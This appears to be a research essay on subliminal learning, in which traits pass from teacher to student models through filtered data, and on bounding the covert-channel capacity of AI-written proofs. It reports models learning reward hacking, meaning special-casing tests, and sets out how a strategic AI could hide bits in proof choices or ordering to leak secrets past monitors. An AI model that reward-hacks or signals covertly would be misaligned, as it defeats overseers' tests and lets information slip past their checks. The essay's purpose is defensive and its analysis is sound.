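Unsurprisingly, a student model copies its teacher's proof style. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that students could also acquire a teacher's favourite animal from training data that contained only numbers. This was the first demonstration of subliminal learning. They also proved a theorem that gives a reason to expect the effect when teacher and student start from the same weights.

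The argument is short if training minimises squared error. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change δ, which includes whatever gives the teacher its trait. Let J(x) be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in the model's output on input x. One training step of size η on the teacher's outputs then moves the student's weights by

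η Σ J(x)ᵀ J(x) δ.

The inner product of this step with δ is η Σ ‖J(x)δ‖², which can't be negative. So the step never moves the student in the direction opposite to the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about.

This holds for any choice of inputs, so dropping some theorems from the training set doesn't avoid the problem. But a checker selects outputs, which the argument doesn't cover. Only experiments can show whether the result still holds after that selection and how large the effect is.

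### Cats from number sequences

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues repeated the standard experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made it the teacher by telling it, in a system prompt (an instruction that users don't see), that it loves cats. They asked the teacher to continue sequences of numbers and discarded badly formatted answers. A second model then removed any sequence with even a far-fetched link to cats, such as the number 9 (for nine lives) or the character codes that spell "cat".

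The student was a fresh copy of the same model, trained on 10,000 of the remaining sequences without the teacher's system prompt. When the researchers asked it in 50 different ways to name its favourite animal, it answered "cat" 67.7% of the time on average over six runs, compared with 2.0% before training.

The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code, even though the researchers removed every sample containing "cat" and used another model to catch subtler references. In a third version, the teacher only paraphrased existing text, and the student still picked up the teacher's preference for tigers.

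Blank and colleagues explain the transfer by a single direction in the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. Let h(s, x) be the original model's activations for system prompt s and task x, and h′(s, x) the student's after training. They define

v_teacher = average over x of [h(cat prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)],

v_student = average over x of [h′(neutral prompt, x) − h(neutral prompt, x)].

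v_teacher measures how the cat prompt changes the teacher, and v_student measures how training changes the student. During training, v_student became closely aligned with v_teacher. A student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher showed almost no such alignment.

The researchers then tested whether these directions cause the transfer. When they kept the cat prompt but removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, students trained on those numbers showed almost no preference for cats. When they dropped the prompt and added v_teacher instead, students acquired the preference. Removing the trained student's shift along v_student eliminated more than half of the effect. The code experiment gave similar results. Adding v_student to the original model doesn't fully reproduce the student's behaviour, so Blank and colleagues don't claim that one vector explains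 everything.

### Four bits over 10,000 samples

Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals. Naming one of them takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, or 0.0004 bits per sample when spread over 10,000 samples. A limit on how many bits each output may carry would have to be extremely strict to stop the samples from jointly naming the animal.

Four bits are enough because the original model can already talk about cats and be made to favour them, and the training data only has to select that tendency. In another experiment, students learned to imitate steering vectors (directions that the researchers added to the teacher's activations) even when the vectors were random. The students' behaviour changed in a recognisable way only if adding the same vector to the original model also changed its behaviour. Four of the 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) never transferred to Qwen, and adding their vectors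 to the original model didn't affect its favourite animal either.

The training data contained much more than four bits of evidence of the cat prompt. The model's average loss on the teacher's numbers was 0.727 nats per token without the prompt and 0.141 nats lower with it. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so each token gave about 0.2 bits of evidence, on average, that the prompt was present. Someone who suspected that exact prompt would need only about 50 tokens to collect 10 bits, enough for a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1. Some of the difference in loss may come from having any unusual prompt, rather than one about cats. An auditor who doesn't know what prompt to look for can't make this comparison, and the numbers look random to a person.

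The student may also acquire a trait related to the teacher's instead of the teacher's own. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 traits, such as a favourite colour, and measured how training changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of 900 combinations of teacher and setting. An auditor who knows about a teacher's preference should therefore also test its students for related ones.

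### Filters that test correctness

Most of the filters in this research check form or wording. Zhao and Zhong's teacher models also solved school maths problems and completed Python programs, which is closer to verified work, but the filters checked for bad formatting and words that named the trait, not mistakes.

This distinction matters less for number sequences. When the task is to continue a list with arbitrary numbers, the only wrong answers are badly formatted ones, so a format filter checks everything the task specifies. One can therefore read these experiments as tests of verified outputs with a very loose specification. A theorem is a much tighter specification, so a model's traits probably affect its proofs less. How much less is unknown, because none of these experiments used a proof checker.

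*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a 2025 forum post, describes a filter that judged what the programs did. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each had one incorrect test case, so the model could pass every test only by cheating, with code that treated particular inputs as special cases. With a system prompt that encouraged such hacks, 28% of its solutions contained them. The researchers kept only solutions without hacks, using another model as judge and checking many by hand, which left 146 examples. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples without that system prompt.

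The trained model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, even though every program in its training data was honest. When the researchers left the encouraging prompt in the training data, hacking became less common instead.

This probably happened because each example also contained the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. The filter checked only the final program, so the reasoning stayed in the training set and the model learned from it. The data also increased hacking in GPT-4o, a different model, so the researchers concluded that the effect was not purely subliminal. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after this training, but still more than after training with the prompt left in.

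One commenter guessed that most of the increase would disappear if the researchers trained on the programs alone. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable but had not run it. A developer can block this route by training only on what the checker examined. For a Lean proof, that means the exported proof without the model's reasoning or comments.

A weak test suite causes a different problem, because even a few hacks that it lets into the training data can directly teach a model to hack. A sound proof checker would exclude them. In the Countdown-Code environment (Wang, 2026), a model can either solve a maths puzzle or tamper with the program that tests its answer. Models learned to tamper from training data in which only a small fraction of the examples contained tampering.

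On-policy distillation gives the checker even less to examine, because the student writes the text and is trained towards the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher can therefore influence the student even if every output is valid and free of the teacher's choices. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that animal preferences transferred this way more consistently than through number sequences, and with less training. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, produced about 90% as much transfer as 20,000 texts. Excluding animal names from the comparison between teacher and student sharply reduced the transfer, but didn't eliminate it when the two had the same base model.

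### Training all the weights

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction,

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices, α is a scaling factor, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends strongly on the LoRA rank. Their student answered "cat" 39.0% of the time at rank 8 but only 1.2% at rank 256, compared with 9.5% for the original model. For owls, the rate peaked at 21.4% at rank 64, compared with 1.3% for the original model. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of animal preferences under full fine-tuning in any of three models.

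Full fine-tuning doesn't always prevent transfer. Tang and colleagues found that a preference transferred in Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also report that full fine-tuning passed on steering vectors when they had added them directly to the teacher, though more weakly than LoRA did. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to reduce the risk in models of about seven billion parameters, but it may not eliminate it.

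The studies conflict on whether transfer depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam, the usual choice, rescales the change for each weight separately. Blank and colleagues got transfer with Adam but not with SGD, even after adjusting the learning rates to reach a similar training loss. They attribute the failure to a few weights with very large gradients, which obscure the weak signal from the trait. Nief and colleagues found that SGD worked about as well as an Adam variant, but Blank and colleagues couldn't replicate that result. Tang and colleagues also got transfer with SGD, using a much higher learning rate. These two positive results are enough to show that switching to SGD isn't a reliable defence.

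Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning fragile, largely because it depends on the system prompt. They trained their cat student with Qwen's default prompt, which says the model is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The student answered "cat" 39.0% of the time with that prompt, 2.6% with no system prompt, and 1.0% with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. Applying the LoRA correction only where the model processed the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect.

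Fragility only partly helps auditors, because those who test under the wrong system prompt will miss a trait that appears in deployment. Small changes can also strengthen the effect. In one comparison at rank 16, replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the prompt raised a student's rate of naming wolves from 22.0% to 75.8%.

### Choosing a different base model

The best-supported defence is to train a student with a different base model from the teacher's. Blank and colleagues repeated the cat experiment with Qwen students of four other sizes, and none gained more than 0.7 percentage points. Transfer between Qwen and OLMo, a model from another developer, also failed in both directions. Blank and colleagues suggest that the direction for "cat" has side effects on how a model writes numbers, and that these differ from model to model.

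*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same pattern for a skill. A Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters answered general instructions. A student with the same base model, trained on those answers, became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters. Nemotron, which has a different base, gained nothing from the same answers, although it reached 80.9% accuracy when trained directly on letter counting.

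With enough data, some of the trait may still pass to a student from a different model family. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none out of 1,000 before training. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

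| Teacher | Student | What the researchers measured | After training | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | "Cat" answers | 67.7% | 2.0% | Blank and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | "Cat" answers | 2.1% | 1.4% | Blank and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-3-7B | "Cat" answers | 1.7% | 1.5% | Blank and colleagues |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | "Cat" answers | 1.2% | 2.0% | Blank and colleagues |
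| Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | "Cat" answers | A few percent | 0 of 1,000 | *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | Letter-counting accuracy | 9.5% | 9.3% | *Beyond Owls* |

Tang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, using small models that differed in their initial weights, training text, size or architecture. They counted the students that showed a stronger preference than every control student trained by a teacher without the trait. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students met this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different initial weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19% met it, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% met it, with a median gain of 2.5 points. Even the lower percentages are well above chance,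 so teacher and student don't have to share a base model, but the typical effect is small when they don't.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* summarises earlier studies in which natural language carried traits between model families more readily than numbers did. One possible reason is that words have much the same associations in every model. Code with descriptive names and comments also contains such words, while an exported proof with standardised names is closer to a list of numbers. Using a different base model is therefore likely to help more if the developer also strips out names and comments. A developer who trains a prover on its own accepted proofs can't use this defence.

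### Ten generations of owls

Student models often become teachers themselves. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait fades along such a chain. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 90 examples that all named the owl, then had it write 30,000 number sequences. A filter kept only digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on these sequences, had it write the next set, and continued this way for ten generations.

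The researchers ran three such chains and asked each model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one step and to 21.1% (38 of 180 answers) at generation ten. Qwen without this training never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

After the first step, the rate fell by about 10% of its current value per generation on average. Ten generations aren't enough to tell whether it would reach zero or level off. Every generation started from a fresh copy of Qwen, so the study doesn't show what happens when a developer keeps training the same model.

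The three chains aren't typical, because Vo and colleagues chose two of the random seeds after seeing that a large share of the teacher's outputs passed the filter. This share ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% among eight teachers that differed only in their seeds. In another chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, so the filter left its students very little data and the owl preference didn't transfer. A strict filter can therefore stop a trait by leaving too little to train on, but it then discards most of the teacher's outputs.

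Vo and colleagues also looked for the trait in the models' activations. They measured the average shift from the original Qwen to the teachers of the other two chains, then how far each student had moved in that direction. At generation ten, students still scored about 58% as high as their teacher on this probe, but mentioned owls only about a fifth as often.

When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the generation-ten students never mentioned owls, but the probe score remained positive on all 20 questions. After the researchers added a generation-ten student's own shift to the original Qwen, still without a system prompt, Qwen mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers. The training had therefore left something in the student's weights that could produce the behaviour, even though questioning the student had not revealed it.

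### Watermarks in a student's outputs

Training can also pass on a deliberate mark. In 2024 Tom Sander and colleagues trained student models on watermarked text, and the students' own outputs carried a faint trace of the watermark. Vo and colleagues note that the trace is too weak for standard detectors, but that a purpose-built test finds it with provable confidence. Sander and colleagues' test reached a p-value below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

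Here training passes the watermark from the training text to the student's outputs. Anyone with the watermark key can detect it there and learn that the student's developer trained on watermarked text, without seeing the training set. Both the data and the student may look normal to people who don't have the key. Developers can use this to find out whether others have trained on their models' outputs.

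### Rewriting the training set

Rewriting every output into a standard form works on the cause of the problem, the teacher's freedom to choose. Let T be the teacher's trait, D the outputs after rewriting and W the student's final weights. If the teacher influences the student only through these outputs, the data-processing inequality gives

I(T; W) ≤ I(T; D).

If the rewritten outputs are the same whatever trait the teacher has, the right side is zero and the student can't learn the trait from them. Unlike the other defences, this one doesn't depend on the base model, the optimiser or the kind of fine-tuning.

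The condition is hard to meet with real proofs. After it was rewritten and rebuilt, the sample proof from the section on capacity could still use any of four strategies, a choice that can carry 2 bits. Ten thousand such proofs could carry up to 20,000 bits, 5,000 times the 4 bits needed to name one of 16 traits. Whether a student would pick up a trait from strategy choices alone is an open question.

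In one experiment, Tang and colleagues kept only a table of how often a biased teacher used each number. They then replaced every number in an unbiased model's sequences with a random draw from that table, which removed any pattern in the order. Students of three Pythia models still acquired 40% to 92% of the teacher's preference, and students of four OLMo models acquired 5% to 36%. A rewriter that shuffles a proof's lemmas but leaves the frequencies of tactics unchanged could fail to remove this kind of signal.

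Developers can also control how often each strategy appears in the training set. If the teacher can prove every theorem by all four strategies, a training set with one proof of each kind per theorem shows no preference among them. If the teacher supplies only some of the four, the training set still reflects its choices of which proofs to supply and which theorems to prove.

A language model that rewrites proofs needs as much scrutiny as the teacher, because it could add traits of its own. In the tiger experiment, the teacher only paraphrased existing text and still passed on its preference. The worst choice would be a rewriter built on the same base model as the student. Using a fixed program as the rewriter avoids the risk of added traits.

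### Looking for a trait in the student

An auditor can test a training set by training two students, one on the suspect teacher's outputs and one on a trusted model's outputs for the same tasks. This takes little compute at small scale. Nief and colleagues' runs averaged just under an hour on a single GPU, including data generation and testing. Nief and colleagues found that results varied more between datasets from the same teacher than between training runs on one dataset, so an auditor should collect several datasets rather than repeat the training on one. The questions put to the students should cover related traits and be asked both with the system prompt used in training and with others.

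Activation probes can find what questioning misses, but the probe that Vo and colleagues used requires the teachers. Someone without the teachers has to build a direction from the original model, and a positive reading on it means little. At generation ten, a direction that contrasted owls with dolphins gave positive readings, but so did a decoy made from two sets of prompts about dolphins. Even with the teachers, a positive reading isn't proof, because under the default system prompt, the chain that never passed on the owl preference still scored 15% to 18% of its teacher's value.

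An auditor usually doesn't know what trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that works without this knowledge, by comparing the weight changes produced by several datasets from one teacher. The changes related to the tasks vary between datasets, while the change related to the trait stays the same, so the method searches for a direction that the weight changes share. Amplifying that direction reveals the trait, and removing it suppresses the trait. In tests on the standard animal preferences, the method recovered the preferences without labels and suppressed them with almost no effect on the students' performance.

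The method applies to students that share the teacher's base parameters, where the risk is greatest. But if all the datasets contain only Lean proofs, the changes they all produce will probably include the ability to write Lean. An auditor would need more varied tasks from the same teacher to distinguish this ability from a trait.

*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) distinguishes traits that training stores in the model's output vocabulary from behaviours that it stores deeper in the network, which are harder to find. For traits in the vocabulary, Madl's detector ranked affected models above clean ones more than 99% of the time, and changing the output layer repaired the affected models. The main remaining risk is deeper behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, such as a proof style that changes when a prompt contains a particular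 kind of secret. Madl leaves this risk to governance and to records of where the training data came from.

### Keeping records of the data's origin

A useful provenance record lists the model that wrote each training example, its version and base model, the system prompt, the random seed, and any program that later filtered or rewrote the output. The system prompt is easy to omit, but in several of these experiments it was the only difference between the teacher and an ordinary model. The system prompt also explains the reward-hacking result, where the developer removed a bad instruction from the training data after it had already shaped the reasoning. A commenter on that post proposed treating everything a model writes under such an instruction as contaminated, even after filtering. If the producer supplies the records, a verifier can confirm them by recomputing a sample of the outputs.

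Records of a student's teachers let a developer avoid teachers with the same base model as the student, and find every affected student if someone later discovers a problem. They need to include earlier teachers as well as the immediate one, since the owl preference survived ten generations. Records don't show whether a teacher has an unwanted trait, and no complete record exists for scraped data, because much text on the web comes from unidentified models.

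The records should also be kept with the student's weights when those weights are used in other products. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a student trained on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. When the researchers used this student to process text prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image, the generator drew cats more often than with the original model.

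## Deciding how many bits are tolerable

After the defences and tests, an auditor has an upper limit on how many hidden bits each output can still carry, such as 2 bits per proof when the producer can choose among four strategies. Whether that limit is acceptable depends on which secrets the producer can see, how many outputs it releases, and what the receiver already knows.

### The Orange Book's limits

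The best-known limits come from the Orange Book. It classed more than 100 bits per second as too much for a system described as secure, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed, and less than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings. The system was supposed to be able to log the use of any channel that could carry more than one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators could notice a serious leak and respond.

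These limits were a compromise, because slowing a covert channel often slows honest users too. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, calculate this tradeoff for a database with copies at several security levels. A user with a low clearance can change a record only if every user of the higher copies agrees, so a program with secret data can signal 1 by refusing and 0 by agreeing. Random refusals by other users make the signal less reliable. With 13 other users who each refuse 10% of the time, the channel's capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.15. But if all 15 users refuse that often, an honest change takes almost five attempts on average.

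Gligor's guide, part of the Pentagon's *Rainbow Books* series, points out that no specific policy justifies the Orange Book's figures of 1 bit per second and one bit in ten seconds. It gives two examples to show that the right limit depends on the setting. In one, a system holds 10,000 classified satellite images of about two million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak 18 images in an hour, less than 0.2% of the collection, and administrators would probably notice a channel in use for that long. In the other, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that are each used for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second could leak a key in under 11 minutes, so Gligor suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.

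Gligor therefore leaves the limits to the people who approve a system for a particular use. NIST, the US standards agency, does the same in its current security controls. The control reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31* requires organisations to reduce covert channels to "organization-defined values".

David Dalrymple tentatively suggests a limit of 2 bits per day for AI systems whose outputs reach people, insecure computer systems or equipment that makes biological sequences. The Orange Book's rate of one bit per second is 86,400 bits per day, or 43,200 times as much. A 128-bit key would take about two minutes to leak at the Orange Book's rate and 64 days at Dalrymple's.

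Logging is also less useful for AI-written proofs. A log can show that a proof used induction, but every proof uses some strategy, so the entry looks the same whether or not the choice carried a message. Gligor describes a similar problem in operating systems, where the same system call can serve legitimate work or a covert channel. Logs can't reveal the content of a leak either, because the sender can encrypt the message first.

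### Short messages

A low rate doesn't rule out a short message. Capacity per second is a long-run average, and Moskowitz and Kang show how misleading it can be. They describe a channel that carries one bit each time the sender uses it. The first use takes 1 tick of a clock, the next takes 2, the next 4, and so on. After n uses, the sender has sent n bits in 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the capacity per tick is

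lim n/(2ⁿ − 1) = 0 as n → ∞.

But the first four bits arrive within 15 ticks. A channel that delivers 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

Moskowitz and Kang propose a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It defines tolerable leakage by the message's length, the time it takes and how accurately it arrives. For an AI prover, such a rule might forbid any one-bit message that a receiver could read within a day with more than 60% accuracy. A single proof with 2 residual bits would break this rule, however rarely the service releases one. The people in charge can tighten the rule when the secrets become more sensitive.

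An AI service can also have a channel that exists only briefly. If a faulty update lets the producer's comments through for one release, they could carry thousands of bits before anyone fixes the fault, yet the average rate over a year would still look low.

### Spending one bit on the most damaging fact

Schroeder de Witt argues that even a correct limit on leaked information may not limit the harm. In Lampson's billing example, an ordinary program is no more likely to leak the customer's credit score than any other part of the record. But two capable AI systems can use their shared knowledge to settle on which fact would be most damaging, so the channel only needs to carry its value.

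Suppose a customer's record contains a million bits and the service can leak one bit. A random bit from the record would probably be useless. But if the sender and receiver both realise that the important question is whether the customer is about to default on a loan, one bit is enough to answer it.

This may look like ordinary data compression, which limits on capacity already allow for. Schroeder de Witt agrees that it is a kind of compression. His concern is that the sender chooses what to keep according to the damage it will do, so a small leak can cause great harm. He concludes that a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions holds:

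- The sender isn't strategic.
- The sender and receiver don't share enough knowledge or experience to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact they could settle on.

An auditor can sometimes establish the first condition for a simple fixed program, such as one that sorts lemmas. It is much harder to establish for a trained model, because nobody has a complete specification of how the model behaves.

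Some evidence suggests that shared knowledge matters. In the experiment by Dineen and colleagues, receivers did barely better than chance once they lost the history they shared with the sender. But Schroeder de Witt cites several studies in which language models settled on the same conventions without discussing them. Two copies of one model also share everything they learned in training, so an auditor would struggle to show that they have too little in common.

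The third condition is the easiest to calculate, but it is too weak as stated. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has an entropy of one bit. A channel with a capacity of half a bit can't convey it with certainty, but it can let the receiver guess correctly 89% of the time. Elsewhere in his note, Schroeder de Witt sets a stricter standard, which requires the channel to carry almost no information about the fact. An auditor should apply that standard to all the outputs the receiver sees while the fact still matters.

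Better monitors may not solve the problem. Schroeder de Witt argues that they mostly help find and narrow channels, while more capable senders and receivers get better at using whatever capacity remains. He cites evidence for separate parts of the argument, such as hiding messages and settling on conventions, but no case in which one leaked bit caused great harm. His argument still shows that an auditor can't infer low harm from low capacity alone.

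### What a bit is worth to the receiver

Research on information leaks offers a way to connect bits to harm. Let G₀ be the receiver's expected gain if it acts on what it already knows, and G₁ its expected gain if it can also read a message of b bits. If gains are never negative, then

G₁ ≤ 2ᵇ G₀.

This holds because a receiver without the message could guess it at random and act on the guess. It would guess correctly once in 2ᵇ times on average, so its expected gain is already at least G₁/2ᵇ. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives a more general form of this result. It also shows that capacity limits what a receiver can learn about secrets the sender never saw, if those secrets are correlated with data the sender did see.

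The inequality limits how many times larger the gain can become, but the gain can still be large in absolute terms. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a system with 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program reveals the password of one user picked at random, which leaks 10 bits. This raises an attacker's chance of guessing all 1,000 passwords from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still negligible. If the attacker needs only one password, from any user, the chance rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances rise by a factor of 1,024.

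A 2-bit message can therefore make a receiver at most four times as likely to succeed. The chance of guessing a 128-bit key can rise from 2⁻¹²⁸ to 2⁻¹²⁶, which is no threat, but the chance of picking the right one of four equally likely options can rise from 25% to 100%.

One bit can be enough to trigger an action, but only if the receiver already has a plan and the means to carry it out. If the receiver has 16 possible plans, the sender needs four more bits to specify one. An auditor should therefore ask what the receiver could do with a signal as well as how many bits can reach it. A receiver that can only file proofs in an archive is less dangerous than one that can run programs or move money.

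Copying a model's weights is at the other extreme. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, and a receiver's general knowledge can't replace most of them. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three speeds of theft. A very fast theft ends before anyone can intervene, for instance if 10,000 servers each send a ten-thousandth of the weights. A theft that takes days or weeks gives security staff time to respond. A theft that takes months or years may end only after the model has lost its value.

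The checks by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues slow exfiltration 200-fold. This could make stealing the weights pointless, but, as they note, such low rates don't prevent the theft of small secrets.

### A budget for 1,000 proofs a day

Suppose a service releases 1,000 proofs a day, each with 2 residual bits. Together they can carry 2,000 bits a day, or about 0.023 bits per second. This is below the Orange Book's threshold for logging. The table compares this service with one that releases a single proof a day and one that releases a single proof in total.

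| Proofs released | Total in a year | Time to send a one-bit signal | Time to send a 128-bit key | Time to send a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in all | 2 bits | First proof | Never | Never |
| One a day | 730 bits | First proof | 64 days | 11 billion years |
| 1,000 a day | 730,000 bits | First proof | 92 minutes | 11 million years |

All three services protect the model's weights, but none prevents a one-bit signal. The number of proofs matters most for secrets of intermediate size, such as keys.

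An auditor can also work backwards from the harm. Suppose the producer can see a 128-bit key, and its owner wants at least 100 bits of it to stay unknown. The proofs may then leak at most 28 bits while the key is in use, which allows 14 proofs at 2 bits each. At 1,000 proofs a day, the service would reach that limit in about 20 minutes, so even changing the key every hour wouldn't be enough. Keeping the key away from the producer is much better, since a producer can't leak a key it has no information about.

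The budget also has to cover everything else outsiders can see. If they can see which theorems the producer failed to prove, each theorem has five possible outcomes instead of four, and the daily total rises from 2,000 bits to about 2,322.

If the producer can choose the order in which the day's 1,000 proofs appear, that order can carry about 8,529 additional bits, because there are 1,000! possible orders. That is more than four times what the proofs themselves can carry. An auditor who inspected the proofs one at a time would not find this channel. A trusted program can remove it by sorting the proofs by their theorem statements, provided that the customers wrote those statements.

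### Information spread over a dataset

A limit on each output can also miss a message spread over many outputs. Suppose the producer wants to reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely. It normally uses induction in half of its proofs, but now uses it in 51% if the answer is yes and 49% if the answer is no. Each proof reveals less than 0.0003 bits about the answer, so every proof would pass a limit of 0.001 bits.

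A receiver with 10,000 of these proofs can count how many use induction. If the answer is yes, the expected count is 5,100, with a standard deviation of 50. The receiver answers yes if it counts more than 5,000, and it will be right about 98% of the time. The service releases 10,000 proofs in ten days.

The same reasoning applies to traits that pass from one model to another, such as the animal preferences that needed only 0.0004 bits per training sample.

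Daily limits don't help when the receiver is a training run, which can use a whole archive at once. The service produces 365,000 proofs a year, which can carry up to 730,000 bits. If a developer pools the archives of ten such services, they can carry up to 7.3 million bits. The auditor therefore needs a limit on the total for each dataset as well as on the rate for each service. Deleting old proofs doesn't reduce the total if a receiver may have kept copies.

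### What an acceptance statement should contain

An auditor who accepts a residual channel should write down the reasons so others can check them and notice when they no longer apply. The table gives an example for the service that handles 1,000 theorems a day. The service's producer has no access to keys or customer data.

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Rewritten proofs and a list of failed theorems leave once a day at a fixed time, in an order set by the theorem statements. Nothing else leaves. |
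| Assumptions | The checker and rewriter work correctly and don't cooperate with the producer. No program that reads the proofs can take risky actions without human approval. |
| Bound | Each theorem has at most five visible outcomes, so it can carry at most 2.33 bits. |
| Tests | A decoder given 3,000 proofs guessed a random one-bit secret no better than chance, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. |
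| Accumulated total | The service can release up to 2,330 bits a day. The approval expires after a year or at 850,000 bits, whichever comes first. |
| Events that reopen the audit | A new version of the producer or rewriter, access to confidential data, a new kind of receiver, or a plan to train a model on the proofs. |

The statement should also explain why this amount of leakage is tolerable. In the example, it is tolerable because the producer has no keys to leak and the programs that read its proofs can't do much with a signal. The limit of 850,000 bits would not prevent serious harm by itself, since it is enough to leak thousands of keys. If the producer gains access to keys, or the programs become able to do more with a signal, the approval no longer holds, even if the bound of 2.33 bits is still correct.

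The tests don't justify a figure below 2.33 bits. An auditor might also pose as the receiver to see whether the producer sends a message, but Schroeder de Witt points out that this fails if the producer can verify the receiver's identity.

A plan to train on the proofs is the easiest of these events to miss. The service keeps running as before, and the developers who want the archive may not know that the auditor approved it only for human readers and a few restricted programs. Storing the acceptance statement with the archive makes them more likely to find out before training begins.
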